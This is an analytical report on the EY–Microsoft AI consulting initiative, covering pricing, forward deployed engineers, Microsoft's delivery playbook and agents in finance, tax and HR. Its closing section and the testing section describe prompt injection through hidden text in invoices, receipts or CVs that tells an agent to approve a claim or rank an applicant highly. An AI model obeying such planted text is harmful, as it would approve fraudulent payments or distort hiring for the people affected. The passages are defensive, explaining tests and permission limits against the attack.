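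In this example, most of the repayment comes from licences. Consumption alone would take 100 months to repay the project. Without any new licences, Shelton's account would hold here only if the client used far more AI. Ten times the consumption, or $500,000 a month, would repay the project in ten months. That is possible, because the number of staff limits how many seats a company buys but not how many tasks its agents carry out. The client may also pay for data storage and other Azure services, which the example leaves out.

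The result is less attractive for EY. If the two partners split the cost of the free work equally, Microsoft would recover its $1.5 million in under six months in the middle case. To recover the same amount at a profit of 20 cents on the dollar, EY would have to sell the client another $7.5 million of work.

The client pays an extra $440,000 a month in the middle case. After seven months it has paid more than the free work was worth, and it keeps paying. The upgrade could still be worthwhile. The extra cost is $528 a year for each employee who upgrades, so if an hour of staff time costs $50, each has to save about 11 hours a year, or 12 minutes a week, to cover that. Many could save that much, but the company gains only if they use the time well, and the surveys of executives have so far found small effects on sales per employee. The client also has other costs, such as correcting its data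 and releasing staff for training.

### Paying by hours, by fixed price or by results

Most clients will probably pay something for the joint team's work. EY's promise of "aligned commercial models" could mean different things depending on how clients pay.

Consulting firms often charge for time, so the client pays more if the travel-claim agent takes longer than expected to build. Hourly billing also fits badly with Hypervelocity Engineering, which is supposed to let small teams work faster with AI. A team that finishes in half the time earns half as much unless it raises its rates. Under hourly billing, "aligned" might mean that EY and Microsoft use a common list of rates and send one bill, or that Microsoft's engineers are free while EY charges as usual. The client might find either convenient, but neither gives EY a reason to finish early.

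With a fixed price, EY might quote $600,000 for an agent that handles claims in five countries. The suppliers then bear the cost of delays and keep the savings if AI speeds up the work. They also have a reason to define the job narrowly, and they will probably charge extra if the client later needs a sixth country. "Aligned" could mean a single price, with a private agreement between EY and Microsoft on how to divide it and who pays for overruns.

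A fixed price for building the agent doesn't cover the cost of running it. A team in a hurry could choose a design that is quick to build but uses a lot of computing. The client would pay for that computing, and Microsoft would earn revenue from it. The client can guard against this by setting a maximum running cost per claim in the contract.

Payment by results ties the fee to what the agent achieves. Suppose an expense claim costs $10 when a clerk handles it and $4 with the agent, including computing and checking. On 10,000 claims a month, the client saves $60,000, and if the suppliers receive a fifth of the savings, they earn $12,000. The calculation depends on the $10 figure, which many companies have never measured. The parties would also have to agree on how to treat savings from other changes, such as a new company card that made claims simpler.

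Judson Althoff, the head of Microsoft's commercial business, has said the Frontier Company will work "based on measurable business outcomes", The Stack reports. EY and Microsoft use similar language about their joint initiative, but neither company has announced that its fees in the initiative will depend on what a client gains.

Commercial alignment would matter most under payment by results. Suppose clerks have to redo 60% of the claims the agent processes, which wipes out the savings. If only EY's fee depends on savings, EY earns nothing, while Microsoft still collects its charge for all 10,000 claims. A client that wants both suppliers to share the risk could ask Microsoft to refund the charge for every claim a clerk has to redo.

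## How the joint teams work inside a client

A team of Microsoft engineers and EY consultants does the work. Neither company has published a plan for a joint project, but Microsoft's public manuals for its own engineers and for consulting firms are detailed enough to show how one would probably run.

### What a forward deployed engineer does

Palantir, a US data-analysis company whose early customers included intelligence agencies, pioneered the forward deployed engineer (FDE) role more than a decade ago. ITPro's *Forward deployed engineers are big tech's latest gambit to drive AI adoption* describes how the role usually works today. A small group of engineers joins the client's technical staff for a fixed period, writes software the client will use, and leaves a working, documented system.

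Suppose a company is unhappy with how it handles travel claims. A consultant might write a report recommending automation. A systems integrator, a contractor that connects bought software to a company's existing systems, might install an expenses package. If the package rejected a certain kind of receipt, a support engineer would explain why. An FDE would sit with the finance staff, notice that taxi receipts from one country always arrive as blurry photos, and write code to handle them.

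These roles overlap, since integrators write code too and EY already builds systems for clients. A clearer difference is that an FDE usually works for the company that makes the underlying technology. A Microsoft engineer who finds a fault in Foundry can report it to its developers. Microsoft also benefits, because its engineers learn what customers need and can reuse what they build.

Microsoft says in a job advert, *Principal Software Engineer*, that its Industry Solutions Engineering unit has operated its forward-deployed engineer (FDE) function "for over a decade". In another advert, the company says its FDEs build data connections and custom applications, and may work on site, remotely or both.

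EY plans to keep "integrated EY-Microsoft teams in the field" while Microsoft helps it train its own FDEs, according to Paul Clark's remarks in OODA Loop. In time, EY could presumably staff some projects without Microsoft engineers. That would let it serve more clients, but the clients on those projects would lose direct access to Microsoft's developers, so clients may want to ask who employs each engineer on their team.

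### A project from start to finish

Microsoft's *Partner playbook* is a guide for consulting firms that build AI agents on Azure from one of Microsoft's templates. It covers the work from the first workshop to monthly reviews after release. Microsoft didn't write it for the EY initiative, and the joint teams may work differently. The account below applies the playbook to the travel-claim agent, and the split of work between EY and Microsoft is inferred from the skills each has promised to bring.

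The project begins with a workshop to choose the process. EY would probably lead it, because its consultants have seen how other companies handle expenses, while Microsoft's engineers would judge which steps an agent could manage. The client has to send people who process claims, as well as their managers. By the end, the team should have a written brief covering the users, goals, expected return and risks, and the tests the agent must pass.

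Microsoft advises its partners to push back on vague requests. If the client wants claims handled "fast", the team should find out how long they take now and what would satisfy the executive sponsoring the project. It should also find out which actions can't be undone, such as paying a travel claim, because a person needs to approve those.

Next, Microsoft wants every goal to have a current figure and a target, and it wants the team to pick three to six measures that the software will later record automatically. For travel claims, these could include the days from filing to payment and the share of claims that a clerk has to correct. EY would probably define the measures and Microsoft's engineers would build the recording, but only the client can supply the current figures.

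The old and new processing times may not be comparable. The agent's log might measure time from when the agent opens a claim, whereas a clerk's records start when the employee files it. If claims wait three days in a queue, the agent will seem to have saved three days that employees still spend waiting. The client should agree on one definition before the engineers write any code.

The team then needs access to the client's data. Under the playbook, it installs the agent in the client's own Azure account. Microsoft offers three levels of set-up: a simple one with public network addresses, one with private connections, and one that fits into a large company's existing network and security rules. Most of EY's clients would presumably need at least private connections. Microsoft says the first installation takes about 15 minutes on a clean account, but a bank's security department could easily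 take weeks to approve it.

Microsoft's engineers would probably make the connections, and EY would advise on privacy and industry rules. The client's IT staff have to grant access. They also have to decide who may use the agent, because Microsoft's template has no sign-in for individual users and the team must add one.

For the prototype, the team generates a skeleton program from the brief and then writes the agent's instructions and tools. One tool might read card statements and another look up spending limits. Engineers do most of this work, but EY's consultants would have to turn the travel policy into rules that software can apply. For example, if the policy allows a "reasonable" dinner, someone at the client has to decide how much that can cost in Zurich.

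The template leaves a lot to build. It includes a sample user interface, but no screen where a manager can approve a payment and no permanent storage for past cases. Microsoft tells partners to state in their contracts that the template is not a finished product. An impressive prototype in the second week therefore does not mean that the project is nearly finished.

### Testing, release and handover

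During development, every change to the agent has to pass four automatic checks. The first checks the code against about 30 fixed rules, and the second confirms that the program builds. The third runs the agent on "golden cases", examples with known correct answers. The fourth tests whether the agent can be made to behave unsafely, for instance by giving it a receipt with hidden instructions to approve the claim. When the agent makes a mistake, the team adds that case to the tests so that a later change can't bring the mistake back unnoticed.

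The client's staff then try the agent on their own cases. Microsoft wants the client to accept or reject it using thresholds set in advance for quality, safety, speed and cost. The team also has to test the off switch and put at least one irreversible action through human approval. EY could contribute awkward cases from its tax and finance work, but the client has to supply real claims and decide which answer is right when its own clerks disagree.

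Microsoft recommends more than 20 golden cases by the end of development, which is very few for a system that prepares payments. An agent that got 5% of claims wrong would still get 20 randomly chosen claims all right more than a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 random claims with no errors. A company that handles 10,000 claims a month has plenty of past claims to test on.

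On release, the engineers install a second copy of the agent in the client's live systems and set up alerts. EY would probably help rewrite the financial controls and the clerks' duties, and the client has to name the manager who will be accountable for wrong payments. A cautious client could begin with one country, or have clerks keep processing a sample of claims by hand for a month and compare their decisions with the agent's.

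The consulting firm has to train the client's staff, because Microsoft supplies no training material with the template. In a joint team, that firm is presumably EY, which promised "workforce upskilling" in its press release. Clerks need to know which claims the agent will pass to them and how to overrule it. The client has to give them time to learn, which is difficult at the end of a quarter, when the finance department is busiest.

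Under Microsoft's standard for handover, the client should be able to reinstall the whole system from scratch without the partner's help, and it should receive documents that name the system's owner and explain how to restore an earlier version. A client could write this test into the contract and withhold the last payment until its own staff have passed it.

After handover, the partner and the client review the agent's results every month, using only figures from the system's logs. Microsoft expects at least one measure to move towards its target within 30 days of release. This standard is low, because an agent that paid claims a day sooner but made twice as many mistakes would still meet it.

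The playbook also allows the partner to keep running the system. Microsoft says its joint teams with EY will stay until "full-scale adoption". Neither company has defined that point, so the client should set an end date.

### How Hypervelocity Engineering works

The engineers in a joint team are supposed to use Hypervelocity Engineering (HVE). Robin Cole, a vice-president of engineering at Microsoft, says in TM Forum's *How CSPs can leverage AI’s promise of everything, all at once, everywhere* that it consists of smaller teams with a mix of skills, AI tools for everyone on the team, and ready-made software components. According to Microsoft's *HVE Guide*, a team uses AI at all nine stages of a project, from setting up its tools to running the finished system. The guide has separate instructions for engineers, security specialists, designers, project managers and other roles.

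HVE centres on a four-step routine for complicated programming tasks: research, plan, implement and review. A different AI agent handles each step. Microsoft's *Why the RPI Workflow Works* explains the problem the routine is meant to solve. When a programmer asks an AI assistant for a large new feature, the assistant starts writing code at once. The code often looks right but may depend on names or functions that don't exist in the company's systems.

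Suppose the travel-claim agent has to match employees with their company cards. Payroll stores each person's number as "emp_id", and the card system stores it as "holder_ref". An AI assistant with no access to either name might guess "employee_number" and write several hundred lines of code that rely on the wrong name.

In HVE, a research agent first searches the existing code and documents but isn't allowed to write the program. It reports names and the exact line where each appears, so an engineer can check them in a minute. A planning agent turns the findings into a list of steps, a third agent writes the code, and a fourth compares the code with the research and the plan. The reviewing agent also automatically checks that the program builds and passes its tests, according to Microsoft's *Understanding the RPI Workflow*.

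Between steps, the engineer clears the AI's conversation history, so each agent starts with only the written documents. A wrong guess made in conversation can then reach the code only if it was written into those documents, where a person has a chance to spot it.

Separating research from coding helps mainly because the engineer gets something short to check before there is a lot of code to fix. Microsoft says that an AI barred from writing code aims for truth instead of plausibility, but that goes too far, because a research agent can still misread a file.

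If the research document is wrong, the planning and coding agents will follow it, and the reviewing agent will check the code against the same document. Running the program's tests may catch the error, but only if somebody has written a test for it. The engineer's time is therefore probably best spent checking the research.

Microsoft doesn't recommend all this for small jobs. An engineer can fix a typo directly, and for a simple feature a single agent can manage all four steps. If the job is harder than expected, that agent can hand it back for proper research.

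Microsoft has published many of its HVE tools as *HVE Core* (2025), a free library that anyone may use and change, though it requires a subscription to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. A client's engineers could therefore learn the method before the joint team arrives and keep using it afterwards. The method costs almost nothing, so the client is paying for experienced people.

### Whether it is faster

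The largest claimed gains come from GitHub's *HVE main page*, which a contributor drafted for Microsoft's public engineering handbook. It reports that HVE trials achieved a 75% faster time to market and 2.5 times the productivity, but it doesn't give the number of projects, describe the teams or explain what the trials were compared with. A team that chose easy projects for its trials could have got the same result with any method.

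Microsoft says the four-step routine produces "measurably different" results from ordinary AI programming, but the comparison it gives contains no measurements. It lists rework as "frequent" with the usual approach and "rare" with HVE. Microsoft admits that an engineer's first attempt will feel slower, and says the routine feels natural by the third feature. Its own FDEs are presumably well past that stage, but some of EY's new ones may not be.

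*Hypervelocity Engineering*, from the newsletter innerloopai, reports that its writer produced roughly 60,000 lines of code in a two-week test of the method, and that a colleague saved 300 sets of changes in a similar period. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since someone has to maintain them. The writer also attributes much of the recent jump in productivity to better AI models, so teams that use the same models without HVE may have sped up too.

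Programmers very likely work faster with current AI tools, but how much HVE adds is unproven. Microsoft could test this by giving two groups of engineers similar tasks and the same AI models, having only one group follow HVE, and comparing how long each group took, including time spent on later repairs.

Even a large gain in programming speed might not shorten a client's project much. Suppose a project lasts 24 weeks and the engineers spend six of them writing software. If HVE makes that part 2.5 times as fast, it takes 2.4 weeks, and the whole project shrinks by 15%. The other 18 weeks are spent on access approvals, disagreements about the travel policy, testing and training. A client that wants to finish early can probably save more time by having its security department ready on the first day.

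### What clients should keep in their own hands

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, is concerned about what happens after the engineers leave. In an April 2026 report, it forecast that 70% of enterprises would have to abandon AI-agent projects begun by FDEs within two years, according to CIO Dive. Gartner cites high supplier costs and a lack of in-house skills. The forecast may be less severe than it sounds, since a company that drops one such project and keeps nine would presumably count among the 70%.

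Gartner's cost estimate is more useful. It puts FDE fees at $200,000 to $400,000 per quarter for each use of AI, excluding the cost of the platform and connecting it to other systems. At that rate, nine months of work on the travel-claim agent would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million. If the agent saved $60,000 a month, as in the earlier example of payment by results, the client would need 10 to 20 months to recover the fees alone.

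Alex Coqueiro, a Gartner analyst, told CIO Dive that without a clear exit plan forward-deployed engineers "quietly become permanent staff augmentation". For example, a client might change its travel policy and ask the engineer to update the agent's instructions because nobody in finance knows how. After a year of such requests, the engineer could in effect be a permanent contractor, and none of the client's own staff would understand the system.

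Gartner recommends that clients pair each engineer with an expert from the business who helps design the new process, and ask for a working version every week. It also advises them to estimate all the work of connecting the system before they commit, and to put the handover into the contract. For the travel-claim agent, a finance employee should be able to update the rules, and the client should hold the test cases and logs in its own account.

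Joint code review can help a client learn how its agent works. Partly for this reason, freundcloud's *Sections of a Working Agreement*, a set of team rules that seems to come from Microsoft's engineering handbook, has one person from the customer and one from Microsoft review every change to the code. The client needs at least one capable programmer to spare for this. A client without one will probably depend on EY or Microsoft for as long as it uses the agent, and should include that cost when deciding whether to start.

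Lane Shelton of Directions on Microsoft warns that an embedded engineer also affects which technology a client adopts. "That's Microsoft's roadmap being installed as your architecture," Shelton told Foley. A Microsoft engineer will naturally build with Microsoft's tools, and EY's consultants have little reason to suggest a rival's. The client needs someone who can judge when another product would work better, ideally someone who works for neither partner.

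### Microsoft Frontier Company

On 2 July 2026, Microsoft moved its engineers into a new $2.5 billion division, the Microsoft Frontier Company. The division has its own president, Rodrigo Kede Lima, and its own financial targets, but it is not legally a separate company. Microsoft said in its announcement that it was placing 6,000 "industry and engineering experts" with customers.

Fortune (2026) described all 6,000 as FDEs, but Foley reported that they include salespeople. Fewer than 6,000 engineers must therefore be available for clients' projects, including joint projects with EY.

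It isn't clear how much of this is new. Foley's sources described the division as a makeover of existing consulting and cloud-architecture teams, and Foley could not establish whether the $2.5 billion was new money. Before the launch, Microsoft said in a job advert that its consulting arm, Industry Solutions Delivery, had more than 6,000 people. The similar headcounts could be a coincidence, but they fit Foley's account. Microsoft did plan to add staff through internal transfers and outside hiring, according to Quartz (2026).

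The budget supports the same conclusion. Microsoft didn't say over what period it would spend the $2.5 billion. If each of the 6,000 people costs $400,000 a year, the figure used earlier for members of a joint team, the investment would cover about one year of employing them, at $2.4 billion. Four days after the launch, Microsoft announced about 4,800 job cuts, mostly in its Xbox games business and commercial sales, so it was rearranging its workforce at the time.

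The change could still matter to clients even if all the staff and money came from elsewhere in Microsoft. One division with one president may be able to assemble a team more easily than several departments with separate budgets. Microsoft can also measure in one place whether free or cheap engineering leads to later sales.

Microsoft's website advertises the division's services with the slogan "No pilots. Scale from day one." Clients should not take this literally, because Microsoft has partners build and test an agent in a separate development system before releasing it, according to its own playbook. The slogan probably means that a team should choose a project it intends to put into production and design it accordingly. That would avoid some of the stalled pilots that EY and Microsoft complain about, but it would also make it more awkward to stop a bad project.

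Microsoft says its engineers worked with the London Stock Exchange Group on an AI search tool for finance professionals, and with a McKesson business on an agent that helps nurses appeal when an insurer refuses a claim. A McKesson executive says nurses expect the agent to cut the work "from hours to minutes". These examples show that Microsoft's engineers can build tools that large companies want. They don't include before-and-after measurements, and customers who agree to appear on a supplier's website are usually satisfied.

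### EY as partner and competitor

In May, the partners divided the work so that Microsoft provided engineering and EY provided industry knowledge and change management. In July, Microsoft said that its new division, Frontier Company, would also offer "deep industry knowledge" and change management. A large manufacturer that wants an AI agent can now hire Microsoft for the whole job, without EY.

Microsoft still needs consulting firms. If each client requires ten people for nine months, 6,000 people could serve about 800 clients a year, even if all of them worked with clients. Microsoft has far more large customers than that. Judson Althoff, the head of its commercial business, told Millward's publication, CRN, that working through partners was "really the only way" to reach them. EY has far more people than the new division, and many have years of experience in tax, audit or regulation. Microsoft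 would struggle to hire such people quickly.

Foley expects Frontier Company to be bad news mainly for partners that Microsoft did not name in its announcement, since it could take over their role with customers. EY is one of the five partners Microsoft named, so it is safer than most. But EY competes with the other four, and Microsoft has to divide its engineers among all five firms and its own projects. When engineers are scarce, Microsoft may prefer the projects that earn it the most revenue.

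This gives EY a good reason to train its own FDEs. A firm that can supply both the consultants and the engineers is less exposed if Microsoft keeps its best people for Frontier Company. Through the joint initiative, EY may end up learning from Microsoft how to do without Microsoft's engineers, although it would still depend on Microsoft's software.

### Rival offers

Other suppliers made similar moves at about the same time. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI launched services businesses in May. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its own FDE unit two days before Microsoft did. Coqueiro expected 85% of technology suppliers to have FDE programmes by the end of 2026.

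The table compares the main offers, using the companies' announcements and the reports by Millward, Foley and ITPro. Entries with "presumably" are inferred.

| Offer | Announced sum | Who employs the engineers | Choice of AI models | Who keeps the resulting software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY–Microsoft initiative | More than $1bn over five years | Microsoft, and increasingly EY | Several developers' models, through Microsoft's platform | Presumably set in each contract |
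| Microsoft Frontier Company | $2.5bn, no period given | Microsoft | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Microsoft promises to protect the client's data and intellectual property; new code presumably depends on the contract |
| Microsoft's work with Accenture, Capgemini, KPMG and PwC | No sum in Microsoft's July announcement | Presumably Microsoft and the consulting firm | Presumably the same as with EY | Presumably set in each contract |
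| AWS | $1bn | AWS, a partner or both | Presumably the models on AWS's platform | Partners keep the delivery tools and methods in projects they lead |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | More than $4bn | A standalone company | Presumably OpenAI's | Presumably set in each contract |
| Anthropic's services company | $1.5bn | Presumably the new company | Presumably Anthropic's | Presumably set in each contract |

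The sums don't reliably show how large each service is. Anthropic's total includes money from outside backers, while Microsoft's may be mostly existing payroll. EY's $1 billion is small compared with the other totals, but it may exclude the large amount of work that clients pay EY's consultants to do.

Microsoft and EY have an advantage over the AI developers because they can choose between models. A team could use a cheap model to read receipts and a stronger one to judge unusual claims, and replace either when a better one appears. OpenAI's or Anthropic's engineers may know their own models better, which could matter for a difficult technical problem. But Microsoft only offers models on its own platform, and moving the whole agent to AWS would be much harder than replacing a model.

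AWS is the most explicit about who keeps what. Its own engineers can do the work, a partner's engineers can join an AWS team, or AWS engineers can join a team that the partner leads. In the last case, Millward reports, the partner keeps the testing methods, the connections between agents and other software, and a record of each project's design choices. The partner can then reuse them for its next customer.

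That arrangement suits consulting firms very well, and EY would presumably like similar terms from Microsoft. It is less obviously good for clients, whose knowledge may help their competitors. In the playbook, Microsoft tells partners that the customer gets the deployed system but not the template behind it. This leaves open who owns the improvements a team makes to the template while working for that customer. A client has the most power to settle that question before the team starts.

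## How AI agents take over work in finance, tax and HR

Much of what a joint team installs is ordinary business software with an AI agent inside it. The software supplies the agent's data, applies the client's rules and limits what the agent can access. Microsoft was selling this software before the initiative began, and its manuals describe the finance tools in enough detail to trace an invoice from arrival to payment.

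### The software in layers

The bottom layer is the company's data, which Microsoft Fabric gathers from separate systems. For an order of office chairs, that means the purchase order, the warehouse's delivery record and the supplier's invoice.

The AI models and the tools for turning them into agents sit above the data. Engineers can build agents with Foundry or the Microsoft Agent Framework, a programming kit, while Copilot Studio lets other staff assemble them with little or no code (Microsoft, 2025). In Microsoft's *EY harnesses agentic AI via Copilot to empower employees, elevate client success* (2025), Edwina Fitzmaurice, an EY innovation executive, describes building several agents, including one that edits her writing and another that argues against her ideas.

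Power Platform runs automated workflows, which follow fixed rules such as "send every invoice above $5,000 to the department head". A workflow does the same thing every time, whereas a language model may treat two identical invoices differently. Fixed rules therefore belong in the workflow, and the model is better used for unstructured text, such as a supplier's rambling e-mail about a late delivery.

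Copilot is the part of the system that most staff see. A manager can ask it in Teams why a payment is late instead of opening the accounting system. In a brochure for clients, EY assigns Copilot to personal productivity, Copilot Studio to business processes, and Foundry with Fabric to commercial applications. These categories overlap, and a joint team could use all four products for one invoice agent.

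The last layer controls the agents. If anyone can build an agent, a company may soon have hundreds without a record of them. Agent 365, which Microsoft released three weeks before the initiative, keeps a register of them. According to Microsoft's conference presentation *Agent 365*, three older products provide the other controls: Entra manages each agent's identity and access, Purview protects the data it uses, and Defender guards against attacks.

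Microsoft (2026) distinguishes agents with delegated access, which act on behalf of an employee, from agents with their own credentials. An invoice agent that works overnight needs its own credentials. This can be safer than delegated access because the company can grant the agent only the access the job requires, while an agent acting for the finance director might also be able to open payroll files. But an agent's credentials don't expire when somebody leaves the company, so each agent needs a named owner who will remove them.

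Clients can buy some of their controls from companies other than Microsoft. In September 2026, EY's US firm chose the security company CrowdStrike for the "Trust Layer" of the framework it uses in clients' AI projects (CrowdStrike, 2026).

### An invoice from arrival to payment

Suppose a company orders 40 office chairs at $250 each. The supplier e-mails an invoice for $10,000, but the warehouse has received only 38 chairs.

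Microsoft's *TechTalk* explains how invoice capture, a feature of its accounting software Dynamics 365 Finance, would handle this. The software first reads the invoice with optical character recognition, which turns an image into text, and picks out details such as the supplier, the date and the amounts. It then fills in what the invoice may leave out, including which of the client's companies placed the order and which supplier account to use.

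The software then looks for missing fields, confirms the currency and compares the invoice with the purchase order. It also gives the fields it has read a confidence score, which estimates how likely the reading is to be correct. If a check fails, a clerk sees the original invoice next to the extracted data and corrects the mistake. The chair invoice passes because the order was also for 40 chairs at $250.

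The software detects the missing chairs only when it adds the delivery record to the comparison, which accountants call three-way matching. The invoice is $500 too high. Under the settings in Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, a person must approve an invoice with a discrepancy before it goes into the accounts. The buyer can pay $9,500, wait for the last two chairs or dispute the bill.

Microsoft's *Automate your Accounts Payable process with invoice capture* describes workflows that use fixed rules to route each invoice for approval according to its contents. After approval, the software enters the invoice in the accounts and prepares a payment proposal.

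The table marks where a person decides. Its last column is a suggestion based on what an auditor would need to reconstruct the payment a year later.

| Step | What a person decides | What the company should record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | How to correct doubtful fields | The original invoice, the extracted values and every correction |
| Matching | Whether to pay, wait or dispute the $500 | The order, the delivery record, the difference and the reason for the decision |
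| Approval | Whether the company should pay | The approver's name, the time and the rule that sent the invoice there |
| Posting | Usually nothing | The accounting entry, with a link to the invoice |
| Payment | Whether to release the money | The bank details and who released the payment |

If all 40 chairs had arrived, the invoice could have gone into the accounts without anyone looking at it. Microsoft calls this touchless processing. The client has to decide which invoices to handle this way, and a limit on their value is a sensible place to start. Suppose 80% of a company's invoices are for less than $1,000 and together make up 10% of its spending. If only those can skip review, clerks avoid most of the checking but still look at the invoices that account for 90% of spending.

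Hardly any of this requires a language model. Character recognition and fixed rules can process the invoice for the chairs, and a client whose invoices are all this simple may not need an agent. Invoices without an order number are harder. Microsoft has designed a Payables Agent to find the most likely order for these, and planned a public preview for January 2026.

Invoices for services are especially hard to match to orders because no warehouse records the delivery. A consulting firm might send a bill for "advisory work, September, $18,000" when the client has two open orders with that firm. The agent can suggest which order the bill belongs to, but only the manager who hired the consultants knows whether they did the work. EY's own invoices are presumably often like this.

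EY's finance team has built an agent that analyses purchase orders across several systems, according to Microsoft's customer story, which gives no figures for the time the agent saves. Elsewhere, Microsoft credits agents with cutting the cost of EY's finance operations by more than 37%, but does not specify which ones.

### Reading tax documents

Tax departments copy many numbers from one document to another. A tax return may draw on bank statements, dividend certificates and invoices from several countries, all with different layouts. EY sells a service, built with Microsoft's image-recognition technology, that extracts information from business documents. It works much like the first step of the invoice example, but a tax document can have far more fields, so small error rates add up even faster than they did over the travel-claim agent's five steps.

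If the software misreads each field with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a document with *n* fields contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Error rate per field | 10 fields | 50 fields | 200 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

If a supplier's advertised 99% accuracy refers to individual fields, nearly 40% of 50-field documents could contain a mistake. In practice, errors tend to cluster in blurry scans and unfamiliar layouts, so fewer documents will be affected, but each will have more errors. Clients should ask whether an accuracy figure refers to fields or to whole documents.

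Human review removes many of the errors but adds labor costs. For example, a company with 20,000 documents a year, 50 fields in each and a 1% error rate would have 10,000 errors in a million fields. A reviewer who spends five seconds on every field would need about 1,390 hours, which costs about $69,000 at $50 an hour. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 1,000 remain.

The company could instead review only the fields that the software marks as doubtful. Suppose the software marks 4% of fields, those fields contain 80% of the errors, and each field takes 15 seconds to check and correct. The review would take 167 hours and cost about $8,300, but 2,000 errors would remain, spread over almost a tenth of the documents.

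Checking everything therefore costs an extra $61,000 and removes another 1,000 errors, or $61 per error. That is well worth paying to correct a wrong income figure, but far too much for a misspelt street name. A sensible compromise is to have people check every field that affects the tax due and only the doubtful ones among the rest. Software can also test, at almost no cost, whether the lines on a tax form add up to the total, as they usually must.

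Software can accurately extract "client dinner, €640", but someone still has to do the harder tax work of deciding whether the company may deduct it. A language model can suggest an answer and cite the rule it relied on. A tax adviser should make the decision, at least where the sum is large or the rule is unclear.

### HR questions and HR decisions

An employee who wants to know how much parental leave the company offers can ask an HR agent, which looks up the policy and answers. A wrong answer can cause serious trouble, but the employee can check it by reading the policy or asking a colleague in HR. An applicant whom an agent ranks 300th out of 400 has no similar way to check the ranking and may never learn that software was involved.

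The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction by classing many systems that affect hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal as high-risk. The table summarises some of the examples in the European Commission's guidance page, *Employment*.

| Use of AI | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants by their CVs | High-risk |
| Adjusting drivers' pay according to passenger ratings | High-risk |
| Giving the best shifts to the workers with the best records | High-risk |
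| Sharing out work in a law firm by billing hours and speed of reply | High-risk |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Improving the wording of a promotion report that a manager has finished | Exempt |
| Answering new employees' questions about company policy | Outside the hiring category |
| Suggesting flights and hotels for business trips | Outside the category |

If a consulting firm assigned staff to projects the way the law firm does, its system would presumably also be high-risk. The travel-claim agent, like the trip planner, is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if managers used its findings to judge employees. The Commission similarly warns that the system for new employees may become high-risk if it monitors workers or contributes to their evaluations.

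The Commission's draft guidelines state explicitly that adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's class, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. In the Commission's example, an algorithm sets drivers' pay, and although humans formally oversee it, appeals rarely change anything.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk HR systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Most of those standards are still late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

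From that date, an employer that uses a high-risk system will have a long list of duties under European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- use relevant and representative data, as far as it controls the data
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
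- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work
- tell applicants and employees when the system makes or assists in decisions about them
- stop using the system and alert the supplier and the authorities if it appears to pose a risk

People will also be able to ask for the main factors behind a decision, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*. Employers will struggle to answer if they can't explain why an agent ranked someone 300th.

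Some lighter duties already apply. Companies must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendment says they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Transparency rules, including rules on informing users, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so an HR chatbot should carry a clear notice that it is AI.

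The amendment also has a large exception for older systems. A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cutoff applies to the date the first unit of that type and model went on the market or into use, so an employer could install an identical copy in 2028 and still be exempt. This could matter to EY and Microsoft, who want to build products once and sell them repeatedly, because a CV-ranking agent finished in 2027 might avoid the Act's duties for years.

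It would have to stay almost unchanged, though, which is difficult for software built on language models because suppliers often replace the models. The employer's lawyers would have to judge whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. Government bodies, one of the initiative's five target groups, have less leeway because high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

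### Risk and supply chain

Much of the work in a bank's risk department is investigating alerts about unusual payments. EY's alliance page lists a financial crime detection platform that combines machine learning with robotic process automation, software that repeats routine computer tasks. An agent could collect a customer's past payments and draft an assessment, leaving the investigator to decide whether to report the case. The dangerous mistake is closing a serious alert, because nobody then looks at it again. A bank can estimate how often this happens by having investigators recheck a random sample of the alerts the agent would have closed.

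EY offers a forecasting engine for supply chain planning. An agent could compare a forecast with current stock and draft an order for a buyer to approve. The main risk is that one forecasting error leads to many bad orders. If the forecast treats a single unusual sale as lasting demand, the agent may order too much every week until someone notices the excess stock. A workflow that enforces a limit on order size would contain the damage.

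### How agents go wrong

An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still be wrong because its data is wrong. If a buyer typed $520 per chair into the purchase order instead of $250, an invoice at $520 will match the order. If the company's files contain two versions of the parental-leave policy, the HR agent may quote the old one. Microsoft's invoice software reuses clerks' corrections on later invoices, so if a clerk picks the wrong supplier account once, the software may repeat the mistake.

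When a consultant's bill could plausibly match either of two orders, a language model may also guess and give a fluent reason that reads the same whether the match is right or wrong. Confidence scores help with only part of this problem. A score of 99% on a bank account number means the software has probably read the digits correctly, but it does not show that the account belongs to the supplier. Fraudulent invoices are often legible, so they can score highly too.

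The damage from a bad guess depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to tools and data can turn a helpful workflow into "data oversharing, tool misuse, or over-privileged actions in seconds". An invoice agent needs to read orders and prepare payments, but it doesn't need to change suppliers' bank details. Withholding that permission rules out one of the worst outcomes, however badly the model behaves.

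Tight permissions are also the best defence against instructions hidden in documents. A supplier could add a line of white text to an invoice stating that the finance director has already approved it. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it, and a language model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text it was only supposed to process. A job applicant could use the same trick to ask for a high ranking. Microsoft says its network controls can help block such attacks, but some will probably get through. Approval should therefore come from a system that the invoice's text can't influence, such as a workflow that waits for the finance director to press a button.

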